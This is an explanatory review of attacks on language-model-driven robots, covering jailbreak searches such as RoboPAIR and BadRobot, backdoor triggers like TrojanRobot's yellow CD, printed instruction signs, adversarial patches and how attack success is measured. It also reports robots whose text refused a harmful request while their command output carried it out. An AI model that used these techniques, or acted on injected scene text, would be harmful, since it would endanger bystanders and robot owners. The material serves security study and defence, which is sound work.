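# Adversarial prompt and perception attacks on robots driven by language models

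## How a robot turns words and images into movement

A language-model-driven robot gets its plans or movements from a model that takes ordinary language as input. An operator types or says what should happen, a camera supplies a picture of the scene, and a large language model, or a vision-language model that also processes images, determines what the robot does next. An adversarial prompt attack changes or adds words that the model treats as instruction or context, while a perception attack changes what the robot's sensors register or how its software interprets the sensor data. Which type of attack works against a given robot depends largely on how the robot turns a sentence into motor commands.

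Older robots ran fixed pipelines of behaviours that engineers had written in advance. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey of security threats by Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), divides newer robots driven by language models into four parts: a planning module that breaks a request into steps, a translation module that turns the steps into commands the hardware accepts, the hardware itself, and a feedback loop that reports the outcome to the planner. Some robots combine these parts. To see the difference, suppose an operator tells a robot arm to "put the red block in the bowl", and the table holds a red block, a blue block and a bowl.

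### Three designs for one command

A planner is a language or vision-language model that turns an instruction into steps or code, which other software carries out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) introduced SayCan, an early and much-cited planner from Google that produces a list of steps. The robot has a stock of trained skills, each with a short description in words. The language model picks a skill that suits the request as the next step, and learned value functions score whether the robot can perform it in its present situation. If the request is to put the red block in the bowl, the steps might be: find the red block, pick it up, go to the bowl, put it down. The model outputs only the names of skills, not coordinates or joint angles, so the worst it can do by itself is choose a wrong skill or put the right ones in the wrong order.

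Other planners write a program. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Act*, gave a language model (OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in the main experiments) a long prompt made of library imports, descriptions of the available functions, worked examples and, at the end, the operator's instruction. The model returned a Python function as text, and an ordinary Python interpreter ran it. For the red block, the program would do roughly this:

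1. Take the picture from the camera above the table.
2. Call the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines every candidate object, and cut out one small image per object.
3. Call CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, to find the cut-out nearest to "the red block" and the one nearest to "the bowl".
4. Convert the two pixel positions into robot coordinates with a fixed matrix, and clamp them to the limits of the workspace.
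5. Send a pick-and-place command to the low-level controller.

In Instruct2Act, the language model writes the program from text alone, and SAM and CLIP process the image only when the program runs. Tampering with the image therefore sends the arm to the wrong place without changing the program, while tampering with the instruction corrupts the program itself. The interpreter catches syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but not a well-formed program that picks up the wrong block.

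In the remaining design, the model outputs poses or movements directly, without a written plan. For *VIMA*, Jiang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a network on prompts that mix words with pictures, so an operator can show a picture of an object instead of describing it. An object detector first reduces each image to bounding boxes and cropped images of objects. The network then outputs one pose for gripping and one for releasing, each consisting of a position on the table and an angle. A ready-made pick-and-place routine moves the robot arm from one pose to the other.

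A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes further down and maps camera images and an instruction to the movements themselves. OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, receives one camera picture and one instruction and emits seven numbers at each step. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, spell them out: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, and one that opens or closes it. A language model can only emit tokens, the word fragments in its vocabulary, so the developers had to turn movements into tokens. As *OpenVLA* (2024) explains, they took the range between the 1st and 99th percentile of each movement in the training data (call the two ends *q*₁ and *q*₉₉) and cut it into 256 equal bins. A movement of size *a* falls into bin

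*k* = ⌊256 · (*a* − *q*₁) / (*q*₉₉ − *q*₁)⌋,

with *k* held between 0 and 255, and the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary now stand for the bins. To the network, a movement is a seven-word sentence. It produces about six of these a second on a high-end consumer graphics card, and the operator's command becomes a long run of nudges: a little left, a little down, close the gripper.

π0 ("pi-zero"), from the company Physical Intelligence, replaces the bins with continuous values. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, feed it two or three camera images, the command and the current angles of the robot's joints. A separate block of the network, the action expert, starts from random numbers *A* and refines them in ten steps,

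*A* ← *A* + 0.1 · *v*(*A*, *o*),

where *o* is everything the robot has just observed and *v* is a correction that the network computes. The result is a chunk of 50 consecutive actions. The model can drive a robot at up to 50 actions a second, and at that rate a chunk holds one second of movement.

### Where outside information enters

Every attack needs a way in, and the designs differ in what lies behind each opening.

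| Entry point | In a planner | In a model that outputs poses or movements |
|---|---|---|
| Typed or spoken instruction | Text in the prompt, next to function descriptions and examples | Word tokens inside the network that controls the arm |
| Camera | Separate vision software (SAM and CLIP in Instruct2Act) | Image or object tokens inside that same network |
| Other sensors | Readings that software describes to the planner in text | Joint angles in π0; none in the original OpenVLA |
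| Messages from other agents | Text from another robot or model | Short commands from a higher-level model, as in some π0 experiments |
| Network link | Prompt goes out to a hosted model, plan comes back | Pictures go out to a server, movements come back |

The most obvious way to attack a robot is through its instructions, and spoken ones pass through speech recognition before reaching any planner. Attackers can also use messages from other agents, which are easier to overlook. Black and colleagues ran π0 both on commands from people and on commands from a higher-level vision-language model that split long jobs into short steps. In the second setup, the higher-level model writes the commands that move the arm, so whatever misleads it reaches π0 as a normal command.

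The network link exists because these models are large. OpenVLA needs about 15 gigabytes of graphics memory, more than many robots carry, and its developers released server software that streams movements to the robot from a remote computer. Instruct2Act sent its prompts to OpenAI over the internet. An intruder on such a link could alter the picture sent to the model or the movement sent back to the robot.

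In a closed loop, the robot acts, observes the result and acts again, so an attacker can mislead it through new camera images throughout the task. The original OpenVLA has no memory, since its input at each step is a single image and the instruction (*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, 2025). Once a misleading object leaves the frame, it affects the model's next input only through the arm's changed position.

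### Why instructions and observations share one input

OpenVLA takes its input format from vision-language models, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the steps. The vision encoder divides the picture into 256 patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network called the projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. The patches and the words of the instruction then form one sequence, which the language model processes as it would a paragraph.

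Putting words and image patches in one sequence lets the network relate any word to any patch. To act on "the red block", for example, it has to connect "red" with certain patches. The layout also lets developers reuse the tools and general knowledge of models already trained on text and images from the web. π0 handles words and images the same way but uses a separate set of weights for joint angles and actions.

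Nothing in the input sequence forces the network to treat an order differently from a piece of scenery. Training on demonstrations teaches it to use words and image patches differently, but does not guarantee that it always will. The same weakness is easier to see in planners, which receive function descriptions, examples, sensor reports and the operator's sentence as one stretch of text. Words in a sensor report, or on a sign in front of a camera that feeds a vision-language model, can therefore work as instructions.

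VIMA is a partial exception. It encodes the prompt separately and passes the camera's view to a second part of the network, which uses the encoded prompt at every layer. Jiang and colleagues chose this structure for performance and did not present it as a security measure. The prompt still mixes words with pictures.

### From a wrong output to a moved object

When a chatbot errs, somebody reads a bad sentence and may disregard it, but a robot's output goes to a controller, which executes it. Another difference, as Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues point out, is that whether a robot's command is dangerous depends on the state of the world. "Move forward" is harmless in an open room but could be fatal at the edge of a drop or next to a person. A filter that screens text for forbidden content would miss that danger.

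Errors can also build on one another. Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of LLM/VLM-Controlled Robotics*, give a short argument for this. Suppose a model picks a wrong action with probability at most δ as long as the scene resembles its training data, and a task takes *T* steps. After one mistake the arm is somewhere that the training data may not cover, and in the worst case every later step goes wrong too. A mistake at the first step then costs *T* wrong steps, a mistake at the second costs *T* − 1, and so on. The total is at most

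δ · (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = δ · *T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of the task's length. With δ at one in a thousand and a task of 100 steps, the bound is about five wrong steps, against 0.1 if each mistake stood alone. Wu and colleagues call the quantity a probability, but it can exceed 1 and makes more sense as an expected number of wrong steps.

It is a worst case, and real robots often do better. In the *OpenVLA* experiments, some arms recover from an insecure grasp, and the training recipe for π0 keeps imperfect demonstrations so that the model learns corrections. Small errors may not matter. Wang and colleagues observe that a slip into the neighbouring bin changes OpenVLA's movement too little to affect the task, but that larger errors in one direction of movement tend to spread and grow as the task goes on. An attacker therefore has to push the output a long way once,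 or push it repeatedly in a direction from which the robot does not recover.

### The test suites and the models under attack

Researchers run most trials of this kind in simulation, where they can repeat a scene exactly without damaging equipment. Two test suites are common. One of them, VIMA-Bench, which Jiang and colleagues released with their model, simulates a UR5 industrial arm over a tabletop of half a metre by one metre. Each of its 17 task templates yields thousands of variants with different objects and textures. Its four levels of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, are familiar objects in new positions, new combinations, new objects, and entirely new tasks. The simplest template, "Put the {object} into the {object}" with a picture in each slot, is similar to the red-block command. A trial succeeds if the specified objects lie within the bounds of the specified container, with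 no partial credit. Instruct2Act, by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, added a version that uses a verbal description instead of the pictures.

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) instead studies whether a robot keeps old skills while it learns new ones. It includes 130 household-style tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must tell two identical bowls apart by their positions. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects in place but varies what the robot must do with them. The remaining 100 tasks mix these demands, and ten of them, called LIBERO-Long, need long sequences of actions. The instruction for one task is "Open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it." The scene starts with a cabinet, a bowl and a plate on a kitchen table, and the simulator records success once the drawer is open and the bowl is inside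 it.

A single action in VIMA-Bench is a complete pick-and-place, so a task takes only a few large decisions. In LIBERO, the model issues small movements one after another, for up to 600 steps in the original experiments, so errors have far more opportunity to compound in the way Wu and colleagues describe.

Researchers choose which models to attack based on what is available. Wu and colleagues tested VIMA and Instruct2Act, both of which have public code. Wang and colleagues attacked four versions of OpenVLA, each trained further on one of the LIBERO suites. OpenVLA's developers published its weights, code and training data, and *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, credits it with removing a major obstacle to reproducible research on VLAs. Open weights let an attacker calculate how each pixel of the image affects each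 movement, and so compute the most damaging pattern instead of guessing at it. Outsiders cannot do this with the closed 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X, which OpenVLA outperformed on average across 29 tasks. Researchers often attack OpenVLA because it is accessible, so the number of attacks on it is not evidence that it is weaker than closed models.

OpenVLA dates from 2024. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) reports that most later VLAs use a vision-language model of 2 to 4 billion parameters, and that many produce continuous actions, as π0 does, instead of choosing among bins. These models still process images and words through a shared network, so attackers can still target them through either input. But an attack computed against OpenVLA's 256 bins would need to be tested on the newer models before anyone assumes that it works on them.

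## What counts as an attack, and the main types

A robot's error counts as the result of an attack only if somebody intended it. A robot arm that picks up the wrong block because its lens is dirty or its operator chose an unusual word has not been attacked. Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and is trying to achieve. For a robot driven by a language model, the threat model specifies which channel the attacker can change, what access the attacker has to the model, what outcome the attacker wants, and how noticeable the change may be.

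### The four questions

The channel is the route by which the altered input reaches the robot. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots, lists direct text, text read from images, transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's memory and other agents. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey, adds documents and QR codes. These channels all carry words, but robots can also be attacked through their sensors with wordless inputs such as printed patterns and false distance readings.

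Most researchers describe an attacker's access using the categories in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024). A white-box attacker can inspect the whole system, including the model's weights, while a black-box attacker can only send requests and watch what happens. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and may know which model does the planning and which functions it can call, but has no control over the motor controllers or output filters. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes even less than black-box access. Its "no-box" attacker speaks to the robot as any user would and cannot refine the wording over many trial queries.

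In their January 2026 survey, Huang and colleagues call white-box attacks the least practical because they typically require an insider or a full leak. That is true of a proprietary planner, but not of a robot that runs the openly published OpenVLA, unless its owner has trained the model further and kept the new weights private. Black-box access also limits attackers less than it might seem. Robey and colleagues attacked a commercial robot dog that accepts only voice commands by searching for suitable requests on OpenAI's models over the internet, then reading them to the robot through its phone app.

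An attacker who would be happy with any failure needs only an untargeted attack. Wu and colleagues write this down for a changed instruction:

*i*_attack = arg min Σₜ log *P*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ, *h*ₜ, *i*′), over all *i*′ with *d*(*i*′, *i*) ≤ ε.

Here *i* is the original instruction, *i*′ a changed one, *a*ₜ the correct action at step *t*, *s*ₜ the state of the scene and *h*ₜ the history up to that point. The attacker picks, from all the instructions close to the original, the one that makes the correct actions least likely. The formula does not specify what the robot should do instead. For a targeted attack, the attacker would fix a sequence of wrong actions and look for the instruction that makes that sequence most likely.

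The condition *d*(*i*′, *i*) ≤ ε limits how far the new instruction may differ from the old one. Wu and colleagues include it so that a simple filter cannot catch the change. People and other software might also notice an attack, so calling one "stealthy" means little unless the researchers say which observer it is meant to evade. For example, a software check may detect a faint change to the camera image that everyone present misses. A printed note on a table is obvious to anyone in the room, but it can still work if the room is empty or the robot acts before anyone reads it.

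### Types of attack by channel and outcome

The table combines the channel with the outcome. All the examples are invented and use the arm from the red-block task and a delivery robot in an office building.

| Channel | Any failure | An action the attacker chose | Stopping or stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction | A rare synonym for "bowl" leads the arm to drop the block on the table. | Extra words make the arm pick up the blue block. | An added condition leaves the planner waiting for an event that never comes. |
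| Words in the robot's view | A wrong label on the bowl sends the block somewhere else. | A note on the table directs the block into the attacker's box. | A fake hazard notice keeps the delivery robot at the door. |
| Messages, memory and documents | An outdated floor plan sends the robot to search the wrong rooms. | A forged message from another robot changes the delivery address. | Repeated false warnings from another agent hold the robot in place. |
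| Camera image, without words | A printed pattern makes the gripper miss the block. | A pattern draws the gripper towards the blue block. | A pattern makes the model output almost no movement. |
| Other sensors | Interference with a depth sensor makes the gripper close too high. | False obstacles in one corridor push the robot into another. | False obstacles on all sides keep the robot where it is. |

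The rows for instructions and messages contain prompt attacks, and the rows for wordless images and other sensors contain perception attacks. Words in the robot's view are harder to classify. The outdated floor plan counts as an attack only if somebody planted it.

Stopping has its own column because it is easy to mistake for caution. *AuthGuard-R* discusses "semantic denial-of-service", in which false but plausible warnings keep a robot halted or distracted. A robot that stands still might pass a safety test that only counts collisions, even though it does no work, which may be what the attacker wanted.

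An intruder on the network link can imitate most of the attacks in these rows, and can also alter the model's reply. Huang and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose model correctly decides to stop, but an attacker on the connection replaces the command with one to continue. The model received accurate input and decided correctly, so this is neither a prompt attack nor a perception attack. Better training of the model would not help, because the fault is in the connection, which lets the attacker rewrite messages.

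### Ordinary variation and sensor faults

A robot may behave differently when the same request is worded differently. Huang and colleagues give the example of asking a robot to pick up a red ball "from the table" or to grab it "off the table". This becomes an attack when someone deliberately picks a wording that makes the robot fail. Suppose an instruction has 20 natural rewordings and the robot fails on one of them. Users who choose among the 20 at random will see a failure 5% of the time, whereas an attacker who has tried them all can cause one every time.

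The formula of Wu and colleagues describes the attacker's worst case, but their experiments do not search for it. They reword instructions in a few set ways, such as replacing a noun with a synonym, and measure the effect. Their results are therefore closer to a test of unlucky phrasing than to a measure of the worst a determined person could achieve. Embodied Red Teaming, a method that Huang and colleagues discuss, does search. A vision-language model writes varied but legitimate instructions, and the robot's failures guide the next round. Its developers meant it as an audit, but an attacker could use the same list of failures.

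Sensor faults can also look like attacks. Wu and colleagues count blur, noise, rotation and cropping among their perception attacks, and a greasy lens or a knocked camera produces similar images. One of their opening examples is a hospital robot that enters a restricted area because of poor lighting, with no attacker involved. But an attacker, unlike a fault, can choose the moment when a wrong movement would do the most damage, and can repeat the attack. Engineers who estimate the risk from how often lenses get dirty will therefore underestimate the risk of someone smearing one deliberately.

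### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, a user misleadingly frames a harmful request to get a model to comply when its safety rules would normally make it refuse. If the model controls a robot, the robot then physically acts on the request.

RoboPAIR, a method by Robey and colleagues, automates the search for such a framing. One language model proposes a request, another scores how fully the robot's reply complies, and a third checks whether the robot can execute the commands in the reply. The first model uses the scores to write its next request, for up to ten rounds. In 2024 the researchers tested three systems: Dolphins, an open driving model from NVIDIA; a wheeled Clearpath Jackal with GPT-4o as its planner; and the Unitree Go2, a robot dog that, judging by its own answers and its release date, ran on GPT-3.5. They tested each system on seven harmful actions, with five trials per action. When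 asked directly, Dolphins complied in 5 of 35 trials, the Jackal in 1 and the Go2 in 3, while with RoboPAIR each complied in all 35.

The standard for a successful attack differed by system. Dolphins only had to produce a dangerous driving plan for a short video, with no car moving, whereas the Go2 had to carry out the requested movements.

BadRobot, by Zhang and colleagues, relies on spoken requests and needs no search against the robot under attack. In tests with real robot arms and GPT-4-turbo as the planner, the arms carried out 68.57% of harmful requests, against 22.85% when the researchers asked plainly. The sample was small, at 35 trials per method. Zhang and colleagues define a robot as jailbroken when

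*S*_L · *S*_A = 0,

where *S*_L is 1 if its words are safe and 0 if not, and *S*_A is the same for its actions. Unsafe words or unsafe actions are enough on their own. This matters because the two can come apart: some models apologised and refused in the text of their reply while the command field of the same reply contained the harmful action. Anyone who had checked only the conversation would have recorded a refusal.

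These figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. Safety training has changed since then, so the figures do not show how often a robot with a current model would comply.

### Why compliance differs from failure

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the robot does what the user asked, harming others. In the attacks that Wu and colleagues study, the user makes a harmless request, but someone tampers with the instruction or the scene so that the robot fails to carry it out. This failure often harms the user.

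Jailbreak tests also count completed tasks as successes for the attacker, while robustness tests count failed ones. An incompetent robot would therefore look secure against jailbreaks but do badly on robustness tests. Robey and colleagues saw something like this when they tried PAIR, the chatbot method on which they based RoboPAIR. PAIR succeeded in only 5 of 35 trials on the Jackal because the resulting plans misused the robot's functions. The researchers had to help the robot become competent at the harmful task before the attack worked.

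Training a model to refuse harmful requests is the obvious defence against jailbreaks, but it doesn't help when a robot misunderstands "put the red block in the bowl", because that request is harmless.

Whether an attack has a target is separate from whether it involves a harmful request. Wu and colleagues instead distinguish jailbreaks, which target a fixed output, from attacks on robots, which they call "inherently untargeted" because any wrong action can ruin the task. They add that simple paraphrasing never works as a jailbreak. Both claims are too strong for robots. RoboPAIR targets particular physical actions, and one BadRobot method rewords a harmful request so that the harm is less apparent, which raised GPT-4-turbo's compliance from 25% to 65% in tests without a physical robot.

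Compliance is harder to distinguish from failure when the danger lies in the robot's surroundings. In one of their simpler tests, Robey and colleagues asked for a harmful action, were refused, and then asked for the movements without the purpose. The three systems complied in 35, 32 and 34 of 35 trials. Without the earlier refusal in the conversation, the second request would have been an ordinary command to walk or stop. The researchers conclude that such robots are "fundamentally unaligned", but that is a harsh judgment of a robot that obeys an order to walk forward without knowing that somebody is in the way.

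### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a system before its owner uses it. The system works normally until a trigger appears. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes the tampering as happening during a model's original training or later fine-tuning. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) contrasts backdoors with jailbreaks, which need an attacker to interact with the robot during use.

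TrojanRobot does not require access to the training of the robot's own models. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) assume that the owner has hired an outside firm to assemble the software, and that the firm slips an extra module between the planner and the vision model. When the camera sees a certain everyday object, such as a yellow CD, the module changes the names of the objects the planner asked the vision model to find. Depending on the version of the attack, the arm handles the objects in the wrong order, leaves everything where it was, or reaches for an object the attacker chose.

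Their definition sets two conditions. Write π′ for the tampered robot, *x* for a normal input, *S*ₐ for the correct actions, *S*_b for the attacker's, and *A*(*x*) for the same input with the trigger added:

*P*[π′(*x*) ≠ *S*ₐ] ≤ σ and *P*[π′(*A*(*x*)) = *S*_b] ≥ γ.

The first keeps the owner from becoming suspicious, and the second makes the trigger work. The researchers ask for a small σ and a large γ but set no numbers, and their physical results show why that matters. They used a UR3e arm with GPT-4-turbo as planner and tested four vision models on 18 everyday tasks. With the trigger present, the arm did what the attacker specified in an average of 17% of trials for the basic version and 35%, 56% and 44% for the refined versions. Without a trigger, the tampered arm completed between 50% and 59% of its tasks, compared with 59% before tampering. One refined version thus lowered everyday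 performance by nine percentage points, which might well make the owner suspicious. The trigger also misfired when GPT-4o, which served as the hidden module in some tests, mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the blue block used as the trigger.

A yellow CD that sends a robot off course could be an adversarial patch or the trigger for a backdoor planted in the robot's model. The two look the same to an observer, but showing the CD to an untampered copy of the robot distinguishes them. If the copy behaves normally, the CD was only a trigger. An adversarial patch would disturb the copy too, because it exploits a weakness the model acquired in normal training.

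### Three hard cases

Intent separates an attack from ordinary variation in wording. Suppose a visitor tells a robot arm to "pop the scarlet cube in the dish", and the arm picks up the blue block. This is ordinary variation if the visitor wanted the red block moved, but an attack if the visitor had found out that the phrase confuses the robot and used it for that reason. The recording of the words and movements would be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to look for evidence of intent elsewhere, for example in a history of failed attempts.

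A printed sign that orders the robot to use a different bowl is a prompt attack, even though it enters through the camera. Prompt and perception attacks are defined by how they work, and the sign works because the model reads it. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) describes such signs as "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism". Changing the font while keeping the message can test this. If the robot still obeys, the attack depends on the meaning of the words, but if the effect vanishes, the shape of the print may have mattered more.

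Text in the scene can also mislead a robot without giving it an instruction. In Instruct2Act, CLIP selects the object that best matches "the bowl". An attacker could send the arm to a box by sticking a label reading "bowl" on it, even though the program was correct. Samarakoon and colleagues cite earlier work in which text on an image overrode CLIP's classification. The label is a perception attack because it changes how the software identifies an object. The term "scene-text attack" covers both the label and the printed order, so it does not specify the mechanism.

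In the third case, an operator tells a robot to go through a door that has a genuine "do not enter" sign on it because someone is repairing the floor inside. If the robot turns back, it lets words in its surroundings override its operator, as happens in prompt injection. Turning back is still right, because the operator would surely want the robot to heed the warning. If a prankster hangs the same sign on a safe door, the sign is an attack that stops the robot.

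The two signs can be identical in the camera image, so the robot cannot tell which is real by reading them. It needs other information, such as a list of closed rooms or an answer from the operator. Telling it to ignore all text would make it ignore the real warning as well as the prankster's sign, and Samarakoon and colleagues note that this would also harm tasks that depend on reading labels, such as sorting medication. An attacker can also remove text. Taking down the real sign would send the robot onto the broken floor, and this is a perception attack because it changes what the camera registers.

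### Where the January 2026 survey draws the lines

In their survey, Huang and colleagues sort attacks into jailbreaking, backdoors and prompt injection. Jailbreaking is defined by what the attacker wants, a backdoor by when the tampering happens, and prompt injection by how the attack gets in, so one attack can easily belong to two categories. They also list jailbreaking as one of the goals of prompt injection. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which hijacks the prompt, from jailbreaking, which evades the rules, but acknowledges that the two often go together in practice.

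Definitions differ most over prompt injection. In the narrow sense, it means inserting instructions into the model's input so that it follows them instead of the operator's. Huang and colleagues use the term for almost any manipulated input, including reworded commands, rotated or blurred images, false laser readings and intercepted network traffic. Including blurred images is odd, because they also say they will exclude attacks on low-level perception. A blurred image contains no instructions, so a defence that looks for inserted instructions would not detect it. Grouping blurred images with forged commands hides this difference, which matters to anyone choosing a defence.

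Poisoned examples are harder to classify. An attacker can corrupt a few of the worked examples in a planner's prompt so that a certain word makes it write faulty code, which then misbehaves when the camera sees a certain object. Huang and colleagues class this as a backdoor because the fault has no effect until its triggers appear. It is also a prompt attack, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and the owner can fix it by deleting the bad examples.

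Later surveys have not settled on one way to classify attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* classifies RoboPAIR and BadRobot as black-box attacks, although Robey and colleagues also tested RoboPAIR on systems that allowed white-box and gray-box access. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) classifies attacks by the part of the system they target and records whether each experiment took place in simulation or on a real robot. It lists both for RoboPAIR but only simulation for several of the backdoor attacks. This record is useful alongside any threat model because lighting, camera angle and half-hidden trigger objects cause far less trouble in simulation than in the real world.

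## How damage to a robot's task is measured

Most studies of attacks on robots report an "attack success rate", but they calculate it in different ways. The same trials can yield 100%, 76.5% or zero, depending on which runs the researchers count and what they compare them with.

### Four definitions of attack success

The simplest measure is the failure rate, which is 1 minus the task success rate. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) use it for VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on OpenVLA through text, images or both. They add that it can also serve as the attack success rate. Used that way, it counts tasks the robot would have failed without an attack.

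Comparing attacked runs with clean runs avoids this. *SABER* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that makes small edits to instructions, and defines the attack's success as the drop in the task success rate. On average, six VLAs completed 93.9% of tasks with the original instructions and 73.3% with the edited ones, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. Counting every failure with the edited instructions would instead give 26.7%.

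Neither measure depends on what the robot did instead of its task. In their study of printed signs, Samarakoon and colleagues look for a match with the outcome the attacker intended. Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, present DURA, a method for making adversarial patches that look like ordinary pictures. Their main measure is the failure rate, but they add "attack precision":

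precision = (1/*N*) Σ *T*_target / *T*,

where *N* is the number of runs, *T* the number of steps in a run and *T*_target the number of steps in which the robot performs the attacker's chosen action. If the attacker wants the arm to freeze and it stands still for 150 of 200 steps, that run scores 75%. An arm that flails about and drops the bowl scores close to zero, although the task fails just the same.

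Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, count only "attackable" cases, in which the robot completes its original task when given the normal instruction and reaches the attacker's outcome when told to do so directly. An attack succeeds if a slightly altered instruction, which still reads like the original, makes the robot fail the original task and reach the attacker's outcome.

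To compare the four, suppose a robot completes 76.5% of its tasks in clean runs. Its job is to put a bowl on the stove, and the attacker wants the bowl on a plate. Assume also that the robot can do the attacker's task whenever it can do its own, and never does the attacker's task by accident.

| Measure | Robot freezes in every attacked run | Attack redirects half of the runs that would have succeeded | Attack has no effect |
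|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 100% | 61.8% | 23.5% |
| Drop from clean runs | 76.5 points | 38.3 points | 0 points |
| Match with the attacker's outcome | 0% | 38.3% | 0% |
| Success on attackable tasks | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The last column is the most troubling, because a useless attack still gets a failure rate of 23.5%.

A targeted attack can't redirect a robot to a task it cannot do, so it makes sense to count only attackable tasks. The resulting success rate then describes only those tasks. For OpenVLA, Puthumanaillam and colleagues report 76.5% success with normal instructions, 69.4% when they directly requested the attacker's outcome, and 91.8% attack success on the attackable cases. If each episode had one target, the robot succeeded with both kinds of instruction in between 46% and 69% of cases, so the attack worked on between 42% and 64% of all cases.

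The simulated result is also a worst case. The search tries many altered instructions in one fixed scene and keeps one that works, and a single run in the same scene confirms it. This shows that a damaging instruction exists for that scene, but not how often that instruction would work if the bowl were a few centimetres to the left.

### What a harmless patch does

Han and colleagues found that OpenVLA failed 23.5% of LIBERO tasks with no patch in view and 100% with a patch computed with white-box access to the model. They also ran a control that many studies omit, in which they pasted in a harmless picture instead. OpenVLA then failed 39.5% of its tasks, perhaps because the picture hid part of the scene or looked unlike anything in the training data.

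This control changes the interpretation of the black-box results. A rival method that Han and colleagues adapted for comparison had an attack success rate of 42.3% with one set of patches and 39.3% with another. Both rates are well above the 23.5% for clean runs but almost the same as the rate for the harmless picture. On LIBERO-Long, the rival method's patches caused fewer failures than the harmless picture (60% and 53%, against 67%).

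DURA's own black-box patches did better, at 86.0% and 79.3%. Han and colleagues conclude from the two controls that the computed pattern causes the failures, rather than the mere presence of a patch. This is convincing for the white-box patches, which left no task completed, but less so for the weaker black-box patches, because a harmless picture alone causes about half as many failures. On LIBERO-Long the gap narrows to seven points, 74% against 67%.

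Failure rates in the control conditions also differ between models. π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its movements as tokens, had a failure rate of 14.5% without a patch and 20.8% with the harmless patch, so a baseline measured on OpenVLA cannot replace a missing baseline for another model.

In VLA-Fool, Yan and colleagues report a failure rate of 19.05% on LIBERO-Goal with one kind of image noise, but their results table has no row for clean runs. Han and colleagues measured a failure rate of 20.8% on the same suite with no attack. The two set-ups differ, so this comparison doesn't prove that the noise was harmless, but the 19.05% alone doesn't show that it did any damage.

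### Percentage points, relative decline and delay

A fall in task success can be stated in percentage points or as a share of the original success rate. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how often a real robot arm could put a bottle into a pot. With a printed patch in view, its success rate fell from 72% to 12%, which is a fall of 60 percentage points, or 83% of the original rate. When the task was moving a toy tiger between bowls, the rate fell from 58% to 8%.

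| Task | Clean | Attacked | Drop | Relative decline | Failure rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle into pot | 72% | 12% | 60 points | 83% | 88% |
| Tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% | 50 points | 86% | 92% |

The patch did more damage to the bottle task in percentage points but more to the tiger task in relative terms. The drop in percentage points is the number of extra failures to expect per hundred attempts. Relative decline is the share of the robot's original success rate that the attack removed, which is a fairer measure when two robots start from different levels. It becomes unstable if the robot rarely succeeds even without the attack, since a fall from 4% to 2% counts as a 50% decline.

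Authors sometimes confuse percentage points with relative change. The abstract of *SABER* gives the reduction in task success as "20.6%", but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative decline from 93.9% is 21.9%. The two figures are close only because the success rate without an attack is so high. For the harmless picture on OpenVLA, a drop of 16 points is a 21% decline in successes and a 68% increase in failures.

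A robot can also finish its task late. Wang and colleagues therefore add a "normalized" attack success rate, which counts a failed run as 1 and a completed one as

max(0, *T*_attack − *T*_clean) / (*T*_max + 1 − *T*_clean),

where *T*_clean and *T*_attack are the numbers of steps the robot needs without and with the patch, and *T*_max is the limit. If a task takes 100 steps normally and 160 under attack, with a limit of 220, the run scores 60/121, or about 0.5. The choice of measure can make an enormous difference. One older attack that they re-ran on LIBERO-Long, after seeing only the first ten frames, caused failure in 12.0% of runs but had a normalized score of 73.3%. Somebody who read only the second number might think that most tasks had failed.

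The step limit also affects the plain failure rate, because under a tight limit, trials that would have succeeded with more steps count as failures, with or without an attack. Wang and colleagues allowed up to 520 steps on LIBERO-Long, whereas Yan and colleagues stopped every trial after 200.

### Photographs, simulations and hardware

In the simplest kind of test, researchers show the model a still photograph, with and without the attack, and score the plan or movement it outputs. This can show that the attack changes the output, which may be most of what matters for a planner that writes a complete plan at the start. It can't show whether the robot could carry out the altered plan, or whether it would detect the mistake and recover.

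For a VLA, a photograph covers only one decision out of dozens or hundreds. Puthumanaillam and colleagues make this precise for attacks that aim at a particular outcome. Let ε*ₖ* be the gap, at decision *k*, between the action the robot takes under attack and the action that would lead towards the attacker's goal. After *K* decisions, the robot's distance from a path that reaches that goal is at most

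*L* · Σ α^(*K*−1−*k*) ε*ₖ*, summed over *k* = 0, …, *K* − 1,

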